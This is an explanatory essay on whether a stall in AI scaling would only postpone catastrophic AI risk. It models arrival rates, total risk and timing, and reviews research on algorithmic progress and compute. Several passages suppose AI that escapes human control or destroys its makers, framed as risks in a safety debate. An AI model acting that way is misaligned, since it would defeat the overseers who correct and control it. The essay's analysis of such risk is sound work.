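# The argument that a stall in AI scaling only postpones catastrophic risk

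## What the argument claims and what counts as a stall

Proponents of the postponement argument hold that a stall in scaling would delay dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) but not prevent it, because researchers keep finding better methods, hardware keeps getting cheaper and the rewards for building such AI remain. Scaling means building each generation of AI systems with more computing power, data and money than the last, and developers have relied mainly on it to make their systems more capable since the early 2010s. The argument is a reply to people who expect this growth to stop and infer that the risk of a global catastrophe from AI will then go away.

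In this debate, dangerous AI means AI capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because someone misuses it. A stall means that growth in one or more of the inputs to AI ends or nearly ends. No general stall is under way in December 2026, since progress is fast and developers are still adding computing power. The argument is about what would follow if a stall happened, so a person can accept it while thinking a stall unlikely.

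### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Dangerous AI is physically possible.
2. Algorithms improve even if computing power does not grow.
3. Hardware keeps getting cheaper.
4. Someone keeps paying for the work.
5. Nobody stops the work for good. So dangerous AI arrives, later than it would have without the stall.
6. Dangerous AI is no safer for arriving later. So the stall only postpones the risk.

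The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, supports the claim of physical possibility with an existence proof. He argues that human brains are physical things that run some algorithm, and that computer chips will eventually be able to run algorithms of that kind, as insightful as any person but a hundred times faster, and in trillions of copies. This doesn't establish a date, which has to come from the premises about algorithms, hardware and money.

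Better algorithms and cheaper hardware can partly substitute for each other. If chips stopped getting cheaper while methods kept improving, or the reverse, progress towards dangerous AI would slow but continue. Funding and the absence of a lasting ban have no such substitute, because a method can't produce dangerous AI if nobody will pay to develop it or every government forbids it. The length of the delay also matters. A delay of three centuries would be as good as prevention for everyone now alive, so distinguishing delay from prevention requires a calculation based on the chance that dangerous AI arrives in each year.

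The word "only" depends on premise 6, the often unstated assumption that AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived in 2030, but a 5% chance if it arrived in 2050, because researchers had spent the extra twenty years learning to control it. A stall that delayed its arrival from 2030 to 2050 would then remove three quarters of the risk, even though the AI was still built. In this example, premises 1 to 5 are all true and premise 6 is false.

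People on both sides of the debate reject that assumption. Byrnes thinks researchers are making slow but steady progress on getting ready, and would much rather dangerous AI came later. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes a more relaxed version of the same view. It argues that scaling has hit a wall and that AI far beyond human ability seems remote, so there is "still plenty of time" to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want from it. It adds that developers who want such systems must eventually face the risk. The commentary disagrees with premise 6 but with almost none of the other premises.

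But the commentary's estimate of the time available is now out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究* that by the autumn of 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had AI writing code and running experiments while people chose the research directions.

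### Measuring the inputs

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Algorithmic progress is the development of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If a new training technique needs half the FLOP to produce an equally good model, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

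Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys. Put these together and the result is effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If hardware comes to deliver twice as much calculation per dollar, and researchers cut the calculation needed for a given result to a quarter, a developer with a fixed budget has eight times as much effective compute as before (2 × 4). Because spending, hardware and algorithms multiply in this way, freezing one still lets the others grow, which is why premises 2 and 3 matter so much.

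The sum assumes that the factors are independent, and they may not be. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require compute. If they can recognize good ideas only by testing them on ever larger machines, a freeze on compute will eventually slow gains in algorithmic efficiency as well. Much of the technical dispute about the argument is about how strong this link is.

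The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers who build them. A stall at the frontier need not stop other developers, since one with a tenth of the leaders' compute can still catch up.

### Compute, data and money

A halt in compute would mean that the largest developers could no longer increase the amount of computation they get each year. This could happen because chip factories or power grids reach their limits, or because governments cap the size of training runs. Dollars times FLOP per dollar would then stay flat at the frontier, and further growth in effective compute would have to come from algorithms. Price-performance could still improve, so more organisations could afford the leaders' level of compute each year. Whether a halt gives any protection depends on how much compute dangerous AI needs. Byrnes suspects that, with better algorithms, the scale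 of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be plenty, and perhaps far less would be enough. He reasons that a human brain performs fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics processor, the type of chip that most AI runs on. If he is right, a halt in compute today would come too late to matter. But published estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of thousands, and his conclusion depends on which estimate he uses.

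Scaling can also stall because data runs short. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text that people have written, and the supply of that text is limited. Once developers have used all the text worth using, they can still buy more chips, but each extra unit of compute improves the model less. One way round the shortage is to have a model practise on problems whose answers a program can check, though in mid-2025 Brookings judged the gains from this to be smaller than earlier gains and confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, whom Brookings cites, expect the largest advances to come from data that an AI generates itself by acting in its environment. A shortage of human text therefore limits only one way of learning. A child reads a tiny fraction of the text used to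 train an LLM, and the shortage would barely affect a method that learned as efficiently as a child.

The most insistent forecasts of a halt have been about money. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, sees an "apparent absence" of business customers who pay more for AI services than the services cost to provide, and expects a financial bubble to burst. A budget freeze would be the mildest kind of halt, because a constant budget buys more computation every year as long as price-performance improves. But investors who lose faith usually cut budgets rather than freeze them at their peak.

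That difference between growth that stops and a level that falls applies to every input. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips every year, each of which lasts five years. Its purchases are not growing, but its stock of working chips rises to 500,000 before levelling off. If the developer then stops buying chips, the whole stock is gone within five years. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls such hardware "digital lettuce", a term borrowed from the economist David McWilliams, because it loses its value so fast. The paper uses the term to criticize the investment boom, but it also illustrates how quickly a collapse in spending would reduce the compute that a stall leaves in place.

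The postponement argument is strongest if inputs stop growing but stay high during a stall, because researchers then keep their salaries and machines. If inputs fall a long way, the premises about algorithms and funding both become less plausible.

### Byrnes's version of the argument

A method can also reach its limit while the inputs keep growing, which is the case Byrnes had in mind. In April 2023 he wrote about people who, like him, expect language models to level off before they become "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. Some hold this view on theoretical grounds, because they believe LLMs are built the wrong way for what transformative AI would have to do. Others hold it on empirical grounds, because today's models do not impress them and they expect the world to run out of data or compute before the models become good enough.

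Byrnes emphatically rejects the inference that if LLMs are expected to level off, worry about AI catastrophe is misplaced. A person who expects them to level off can be fairly confident that transformative AI is not imminent, he says, but has no reason to be much more confident that it will go well when it comes. The case for concern is older than LLMs and never depended on them. The AI of 2023 was wildly different from that of ten or twenty years before, and he considers another ten or twenty years more than enough for someone to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander has since attacked the same inference by asking how soon a new method is likely to appear.

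Byrnes writes in the post that he would be slightly less worried if he believed LLMs were sufficient for transformative AI. He expects the dangerous systems to rely far more on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward, and he thinks this makes them harder to keep safe. On his view, a dead end for language models, usually seen as reassuring, would lead to a later but greater danger.

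In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the post saying that he stands by the argument but regrets the word "plateau". He gives the example of chess engines, which are still improving but are not going to take over the world. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17 from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16 from 2023. He now writes that he should have said LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others that are indispensable to transformative AI. "Plateau" could still apply in a strained sense. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess engine would stay at 50% however strong its chess became.

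The correction makes Byrnes's view compatible with the rapid progress of 2026 but also harder to test. A rising score now counts against it only if the score measures one of the missing abilities, and Byrnes declines to describe those in public for fear of helping someone build them. This doesn't weaken the reply to the complacent inference, which never depended on his being right about LLMs. The reply does depend on the field staying active and well funded, but Byrnes takes that for granted, so his post lends little support to premise 4, that someone keeps paying.

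### Those who draw comfort from a stall

Few writers explicitly claim that a stall would make AI safe forever. More often, an author argues that dangerous AI is far off, or that current methods will not produce it, and then treats the subject as settled.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, compares planning for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to planning fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he writes that a bioethicist who lectured on such fences would first have to explain why anyone should expect cloned dinosaurs. He says he will start worrying about fences once someone convinces him that the cloning is close. Byrnes replied in the comments that if Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, he should say so, and if he thinks it is possible but certainly more than twenty years away, he is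 overconfident. If Newport thinks it might come within twenty years, Byrnes argued, it deserves planning now, as pensions and infrastructure do. Byrnes added that talks about fences would be entirely sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and some founders of the field were warning that success could mean human extinction.

Another reader made a better objection than Newport's. This reader pointed out that the fact that brains are physical does not make superintelligence feasible, because the same reasoning implies that mind reading ought to be possible, and nobody seems close to it. The objection does not refute premise 1, but it shows that the premise establishes little by itself, since something can be physically possible and stay out of reach for centuries.

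Newport has since hardened his position. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes of superintelligent machines, "We don't even know if they're possible." He adds that if they are possible, we still need many key innovations to build them, and scaling up LLMs will not be nearly enough. Only his doubt that such machines are possible contradicts the postponement argument. His other claims are about timing, and Byrnes largely shares them.

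El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, argues from diminishing returns. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in the first half of the 2020s, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, and gains on any exam shrink as scores approach the maximum, so the figures are weak evidence of whether AI itself was slowing. He asks only for more scepticism about *near-term* catastrophe, which someone who thinks a stall merely postpones catastrophe could accept.

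David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He praised AI progress. In his account, the pessimists had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but rival companies' models had stayed close together. This is an argument against one route to catastrophe, and it does not depend on a stall.

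Sarah Constantin, who has since changed her mind, published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" in April 2023. As Byrnes noticed, she agreed in it that human-level AI was possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that giving it human values was hard and perhaps impossible. Byrnes thought the essay should have had a different title, because she denied only that such AI would come soon and through scaling LLMs.

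In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin later withdrew the essay. She had assumed that leaving the prevailing method would be career suicide for a researcher, and that nobody would fund an expensive alternative. For example, she had expected no serious money to go into robots trained by AI, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She now holds that difficulty, expense or weirdness cannot permanently block something lucrative enough, "absent prohibition by force". This is close to premises 4 and 5, with the exception included. However, her examples come from a boom, when money for unusual ideas was easy to find, so they don't show how many of those ideas would be funded after a crash.

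## When postponing a danger differs from preventing it

Constantin claims that difficulty cannot permanently block something lucrative, but neither that claim nor premises 1 to 5 include a date. To tell whether a stall would only delay dangerous AI or might prevent it, we can add up the chances of such AI arriving in each year.

### The arrival rate

The arrival rate, written h(t), is the chance per year that somebody builds dangerous AI at time t, given that nobody has built it before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate and use it for deaths and machine failures. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance that dangerous AI has not arrived is about 95% after one year, about 90% after two, and so on down. For a rate that varies, the same repeated multiplication gives

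chance of no arrival by year T = exp(−∫ h(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

The chance that dangerous AI has arrived by year T is 1 − exp(−x), where x is the sum of the yearly rates up to year T and exp(−x) is 1 divided by e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. At 5% a year, the rates add up to 2.5 over fifty years. Since exp(−2.5) is about 8%, the chance of arrival by then is about 92%. At 2.5% a year, the chance is about 71% after fifty years and reaches about 92% after a hundred.

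The chance that dangerous AI never arrives depends on the sum of its yearly arrival rates over all future years. If the rate always stays above some positive floor, however low, the sum grows without limit and that chance shrinks to zero. But if the rate falls fast enough, the sum stays finite and some chance remains. For example, a rate that starts at 5% a year and decays with a ten-year time constant, falling to about 37% of its previous value every ten years, adds up to 0.5 over all time. The chance that dangerous AI ever arrives is then only about 39%, and most of that (27 percentage points) falls in the first ten years.

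Dangerous AI is also certain to arrive eventually if its yearly chance of arriving falls towards zero too slowly. Suppose that chance starts at 5% and falls to half that after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on. The cumulative chance of arrival is then 59% after fifty years and 90% after a thousand, and it keeps climbing towards 100%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described the same condition in *The Future of Humanity*, writing that a civilisation's cycle of collapse and recovery will end "with probability one" unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero quickly enough. An optimist therefore has to show that a stall would make the yearly chance of dangerous AI fall quickly, not just that the chance would fall every year.

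A stall that freezes all progress for ten years and then ends postpones each danger by ten years. If research continues at half speed, a danger that would have arrived in twenty years arrives in forty, which is also postponement. A stall can prevent a danger if it creates some probability that the danger never arrives, perhaps because investors leave, specialists retire and fewer people try each year.

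All this assumes that the rate at which dangerous AI arrives is known, but people such as Newport doubt that superintelligent machines are possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI is impossible, and a 90% chance that the rate is 5% a year. If fifty years then pass without an arrival, the chance that it is impossible rises to 58%. If a stall had cut the rate to 1% a year, the same fifty years would be much weaker evidence. They would raise the chance only to about 15%, because the stall would largely explain why dangerous AI had not arrived.

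### Total risk

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, called in July 2026 for deliberately delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Such a delay would change when superintelligence arrives, not whether it does, so it helps only if arrival in 2040 would be safer than arrival sooner.

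To include that, let r(t) be the risk on arrival, the chance of catastrophe given that dangerous AI arrives at time t. Let f(t) be the density of arrival dates, which is the arrival rate at t multiplied by the chance that nothing has arrived before. Then

total risk = ∫ f(t) × r(t) dt

Total risk is the sum, over all possible dates, of the chance that dangerous AI arrives on that date multiplied by r, the danger if it arrives then. If r is the same at every date, total risk is r times the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives, so a delay that only shifts the arrival dates leaves it unchanged. If r halves every ten years, a ten-year shift halves every term and therefore the total.

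The invented figures used earlier, a 20% risk in 2030 and 5% in 2050, fit a risk that halves every ten years. The table combines a 20% starting risk with four arrival rates.

| Arrival rate | Arrival within 50 years | Arrival ever | Total risk if r stays at 20% | Total risk if r halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stall: 5% a year throughout | 92% | 100% | 20% | 8.4% |
| Shift: zero for ten years, then 5% | 86% | 100% | 20% | 4.2% |
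| Stretch: 2.5% a year throughout | 71% | 100% | 20% | 5.3% |
| Truncation: 5% at first, decaying with a ten-year time constant | 39% | 39% | 7.9% | 4.9% |

In the last column, the ten-year shift leaves less risk than the truncation does, even though the shift prevents nothing and the truncation gives a 61% chance that dangerous AI never comes. This is because the truncated rate is still close to 5% in the early years, when arrival is most dangerous, and the shift rules out arrival in exactly those years. If r does fall this fast, a short and complete halt now does more good than a slow loss of interest that might end the field forever. If r rose with time instead, a shift would increase the risk.

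### Why a fixed horizon misleads

Questions about AI risk often have a cut-off date, such as the chance of a catastrophe before 2100. At 5% a year from the end of 2026, the chance that dangerous AI arrives by the end of 2100 is about 98%. If a stall delays every arrival date by sixty years, that chance drops to 50%. If r, the chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe, stays at 20%, the risk of catastrophe before 2100 falls from about 20% to about 10%. A forecaster would report that the stall had halved the danger, even though the risk over all time had not changed. A delay of 75 years would reduce the forecast risk before 2100 to zero.

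Two people can agree about every arrival rate and still disagree about whether a stall prevents catastrophe, because one of them stops counting earlier. There are respectable reasons to use a cut-off. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has little reason to look past 2100, and nobody can forecast the 23rd century in any detail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider a period of a few thousand years. One way they say humanity might survive AI is a "technical plateau", in which the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. They consider two familiar reasons to expect a plateau, that scaling language models will not produce planning and that human-written data will run out. They reply that both may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. This reply is the postponement argument, and it depends on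 the time frame they chose.

### The risk of waiting

A delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a particular state, from step or transition risks, which come from moving to a new one. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates state risk with asteroids. If nobody deflects them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Step risk does not generally grow with the length of the transition, so there is no general presumption for or against postponing it.

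The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. The label fits loss of control better than misuse. Once AI that could help someone start a pandemic exists, someone has another chance to use it that way each year, so misuse is partly a state risk. The r(t) in the formula therefore has to cover the years after arrival as well as the arrival.

Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, together carry a 0.1% chance of global catastrophe each year, and that safe advanced AI would end them. A fifty-year delay then adds about five percentage points of risk from those sources. If premise 6 is true and AI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, the delay does not reduce the risk from AI, so a stall that only postpones that risk increases the overall risk of catastrophe.

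If r falls over time, waiting also has a benefit. In *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, also from the EA Forum, a longer wait adds state risk but gives people more time to find and reduce the risks of the transition. If r starts at 20% and halves every ten years, the first year of waiting cuts the risk from AI by 1.3 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of risk from everything else. Each further year reduces the total risk by less than the one before, and after about 38 years, waiting longer adds more risk than it removes. If r halved every year, that point would come after about seven years. If it halved only every two centuries, waiting would add more risk than it removed from the start.

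Bostrom found a similar pattern in later work on when to launch superintelligence. According to Mindplex's summary, *Bostrom on AI development*, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching soon, and only an intermediate rate justifies a longer delay. The best delays are typically months or single-digit years, shorter than 38 years largely because he also counts the deaths of people now alive whom earlier access to advanced medicine might have saved.

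The size of the state risks is disputed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged them low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on the book, records that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, appealing to the Great Filter, the supposed obstacle that stops most life from spreading visibly through space. The argument is usually that an AI that destroyed its makers would probably survive and spread, so the absence of visible life elsewhere suggests dangers other than AI. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows whether the obstacle lies ahead of humanity or life on Earth passed it long ago.

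### The completion conjecture

The postponement argument needs a reason to think that the arrival rate will not fade away during a stall. The most general reason offered is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a broader version that covers all capabilities the laws of physics allow. In terms of arrival rates, Bostrom claims that the sum of the yearly rates for each important capability grows without limit.

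A stall in scaling falls far short of the exception. The conjecture stops applying only if research effectively ceases, and research can continue when computing power stops growing. Bostrom expects even neglected capabilities to be developed eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. If the world lost interest in AI but kept improving its computers, its mathematics and its knowledge of the brain, dangerous AI would become easier to build every year, so the number of people trying to build it could fall without lowering the arrival rate.

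Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

He points out that a long series of hard but feasible steps can delay a goal without making it unreachable. A permanent barrier would need a different kind of problem, such as a huge system that fails at the slightest error and that nobody can build by trial and error or test in parts. Intelligence is unlikely to be such a problem, because evolution produced human brains by trial and error. There may also be a way around a failure to understand intelligence. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in thin slices, reconstructing its network of neurons by computer and running the result as software. Better scanners and faster computers would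 reduce, but not eliminate, the understanding this requires.

One of his arguments doesn't carry over to AI. He argues that humanity is unlikely to level off before a "posthuman condition", a radical change in human life that could come through several technologies. Preventing it would require barriers to biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, which he says seems unlikely. But the postponement argument is about AI alone, so a single barrier that blocked AI would be enough to defeat it.

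Bostrom sees more obstacles to deliberate refusal. Enough people would have to turn against further development, no country or underground movement could be free to continue it, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. Means of enforcement such as worldwide surveillance or mind control might themselves transform human life. Even so, he concedes that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could hold technology at one level for a long time.

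### Objections to inevitability

The completion conjecture is a weaker claim than what critics call technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people choose. Bostrom accepts that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions, and that technology may reach points where it could take quite different paths. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it, but this matters less for AI than for a stored weapon, since a developer who trains a system usually runs it, if only to test it.

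Another objection is that if voters and officials believe nothing can stop a technology, they are less likely to try, and the arrival rate stays high partly because everyone expects it to. Dotson (2015), in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*, describes technological determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised and draws on research into how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. Dotson extends the criticism to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation". The belief in inevitability may still be true, but a forecast of the arrival rate can't serve as neutral evidence against a policy meant to lower it.

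The model's constant arrival rate treats every year as a fresh draw, as in radioactive decay, but research funding and law don't work like that. Whatever kept people from building dangerous AI last year, such as a treaty, a chip shortage or a missing idea, will probably still be there next year. A long run of quiet years can therefore come from one lasting obstacle rather than luck. Anyone arguing for a positive floor on the arrival rate has to explain why every such obstacle would eventually fail. The most plausible reason is competition, because it only takes one company or government to break ranks, and the gains from doing so grow as the others hold back. Particular people's decisions can easily outweigh that pressure for a few years, but over several generations, people who never agreed to the decision have to keep making it.

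### What "eventually" can support

Even a tiny yearly chance of dangerous AI arriving adds up over long periods. Keeping the total chance below 10% over fifty years requires an average rate of no more than about 1 in 475 a year. Over a thousand years, the limit is about 1 in 9,500. Anyone who says that a stall would prevent dangerous AI for good is claiming that the rate would stay roughly this low, and would need to name something that could keep it there for so long.

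History offers little guidance on either side. Cappelen and colleagues observe that accidents have led societies to turn away from some technologies, but that none of those lessons has shaped technology for a thousand years. Organised research hasn't lasted that long either. Bostrom himself notes that for most of human history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. The few centuries of faster change since then give little basis for concluding that the search will never stop.

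He also asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come soon: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" The question is a fair one to put to Newport, but agreeing that dangerous AI will arrive within 10,000 years concedes very little. If it had a 0.1% chance of arriving each year, it would be certain to arrive eventually, but the chance of it arriving within fifty years would be about 5%, and the average wait would be a thousand years. If the risk of catastrophe on arrival started at 20% and halved every ten years, the total risk would be about 0.3%. If the risk on arrival instead stopped falling at 2%, the total risk would be at least 2%, however long the wait.

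## Whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute and data

Since the early 2010s, researchers have kept finding ways to get the same results from less compute. This is weaker evidence than it looks for premise 2, that algorithms improve even if computing power does not grow, because compute grew several-fold a year throughout that time. A forecast for a stall has to separate improvement due to new ideas from improvement due to running those ideas on bigger machines, and the usual figures combine the two.

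### Measuring better methods

Researchers usually measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for equal performance

For language models, equal performance usually means equal loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

Nobody reruns each year's methods side by side at full scale, so researchers estimate algorithmic progress from released models. In February 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI described two ways to do this. Researchers can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it in successive years and see how fast the required compute fell. Or they can fit a statistical model that links compute, capability and release date across many models at once. Ho and colleagues had used both methods in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*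 (2024). They estimated from hundreds of language models that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling roughly every eight months.

The estimate is shaky. Its 95% confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold gain per year. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, objected that the statistical model assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. His own guess for recent progress, counting every stage of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

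Using a single yearly figure also requires assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a huge one. If the proportion varies with model size, the 22,000-fold gain is a poor guide to algorithmic progress during a stall, even if the number is right.

### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much each improvement contributed to the gain. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. The replaced components included the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and the scheme that encodes each word's position in a sentence. After each replacement in these ablation experiments, they measured how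 much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the components gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlap. The team then included other researchers' estimates for three things it had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a large model for each word. This raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

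They found much of it by training models of different sizes. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, a leading design for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a passage one word at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer compares all the words with one another at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, measured above the floor that no model can beat, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. When the team compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked the main refinements made since 2017, the gap hardly changed with size.

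The switch to the Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the compute available. Gundlach and colleagues identify another, which is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The earlier rule wasted little compute in small models and more in large ones, so correcting it helped large developers most.

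Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these gains to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the shares in the table are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change in method | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
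| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small improvements might explain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small training run, the whole gain might be only about 20-fold. At their traditional pace, chips improve about 32-fold over ten years.

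### What happens to such gains when compute stops

The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so if a developer adopts the Transformer and its compute then stops growing, the advantage stops growing too. While compute is growing, the advantage widens every year without any new invention, because each model is larger than the last. A statistician who looks only at dates will record that widening as algorithmic progress.

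Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM's, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Projecting the 63% growth into a stall would therefore assume that compute was still increasing.

By a rough calculation from their figures, the whole reconstructed gain averaged about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, while the 2.6-fold part that does not depend on scale averaged about 9% a year. But 9% is too pessimistic as a forecast for a stall, because developers would keep the large amount of compute they already had. A developer with 2023's compute that still used LSTMs would have gained the full 352-fold by switching to the Transformer. New scale-dependent methods would still bring gains during a stall, each as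 a single jump whose size depends on the level at which compute was frozen. Progress would then depend on how often researchers find something as good as the Transformer, which happened only once in this period.

Researchers might also fail to recognize a method that helps only above the frozen scale, because it would look useless in every experiment they could run. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable methods may even make small models worse.

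The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about 14,000 times fewer than the largest version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that the scaling experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent for the gap's growth would change the result about threefold. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the total when the team varies the difference in exponents by 25%. But few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

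The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress consists mainly of scaling up old inventions. He thinks better data explains it more easily.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more persuaded, writing in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that the formula for effective compute, which simply multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, misdescribes past progress. Results from models this small can't establish how much algorithmic progress depends on scale at today's frontier, but they are good reason not to assume that the historical rate would continue during a stall.

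### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, studied how much compute researchers needed to discover the methods now in use. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the compute its experiments had used or work out the capacity of the hardware they ran on.

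Half of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap equal to what was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Half would also have been possible for a group with only eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many developers used to train models in 2024. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they only rearranged the same arithmetic to run faster, though some still needed many chips for a brief test. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

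This doesn't contradict Gundlach's result. The inventors of the Transformer, which appears in both studies, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, yet its advantage over the LSTM was largest in models that used hundreds of times as much compute. A method can take little compute to discover and still need a lot to be useful. Barnett's count is evidence about whether researchers would keep having ideas during a stall, and Gundlach's result is evidence about how useful those ideas would be once compute stopped growing.

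Barnett's count probably understates the compute that discovery took. He could include only the experiments that successful papers reported, not the failures that came before them. Many of those papers never checked that the method worked in large models, a step that can take far more compute than the original work. The sample also leaves out anything that closed developers such as OpenAI and Google have not published.

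Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this growth continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train a frontier model in 2025. The requirement would reach the level of those 2025 models between 2030 and 2033. If scaling stalled but today's machines kept running, researchers would therefore have enough compute to keep making discoveries for several years, after which a shortage might begin to limit them. The trend may overstate how much compute innovations need, since researchers with more hardware tend to run larger experiments whether or not they have to.

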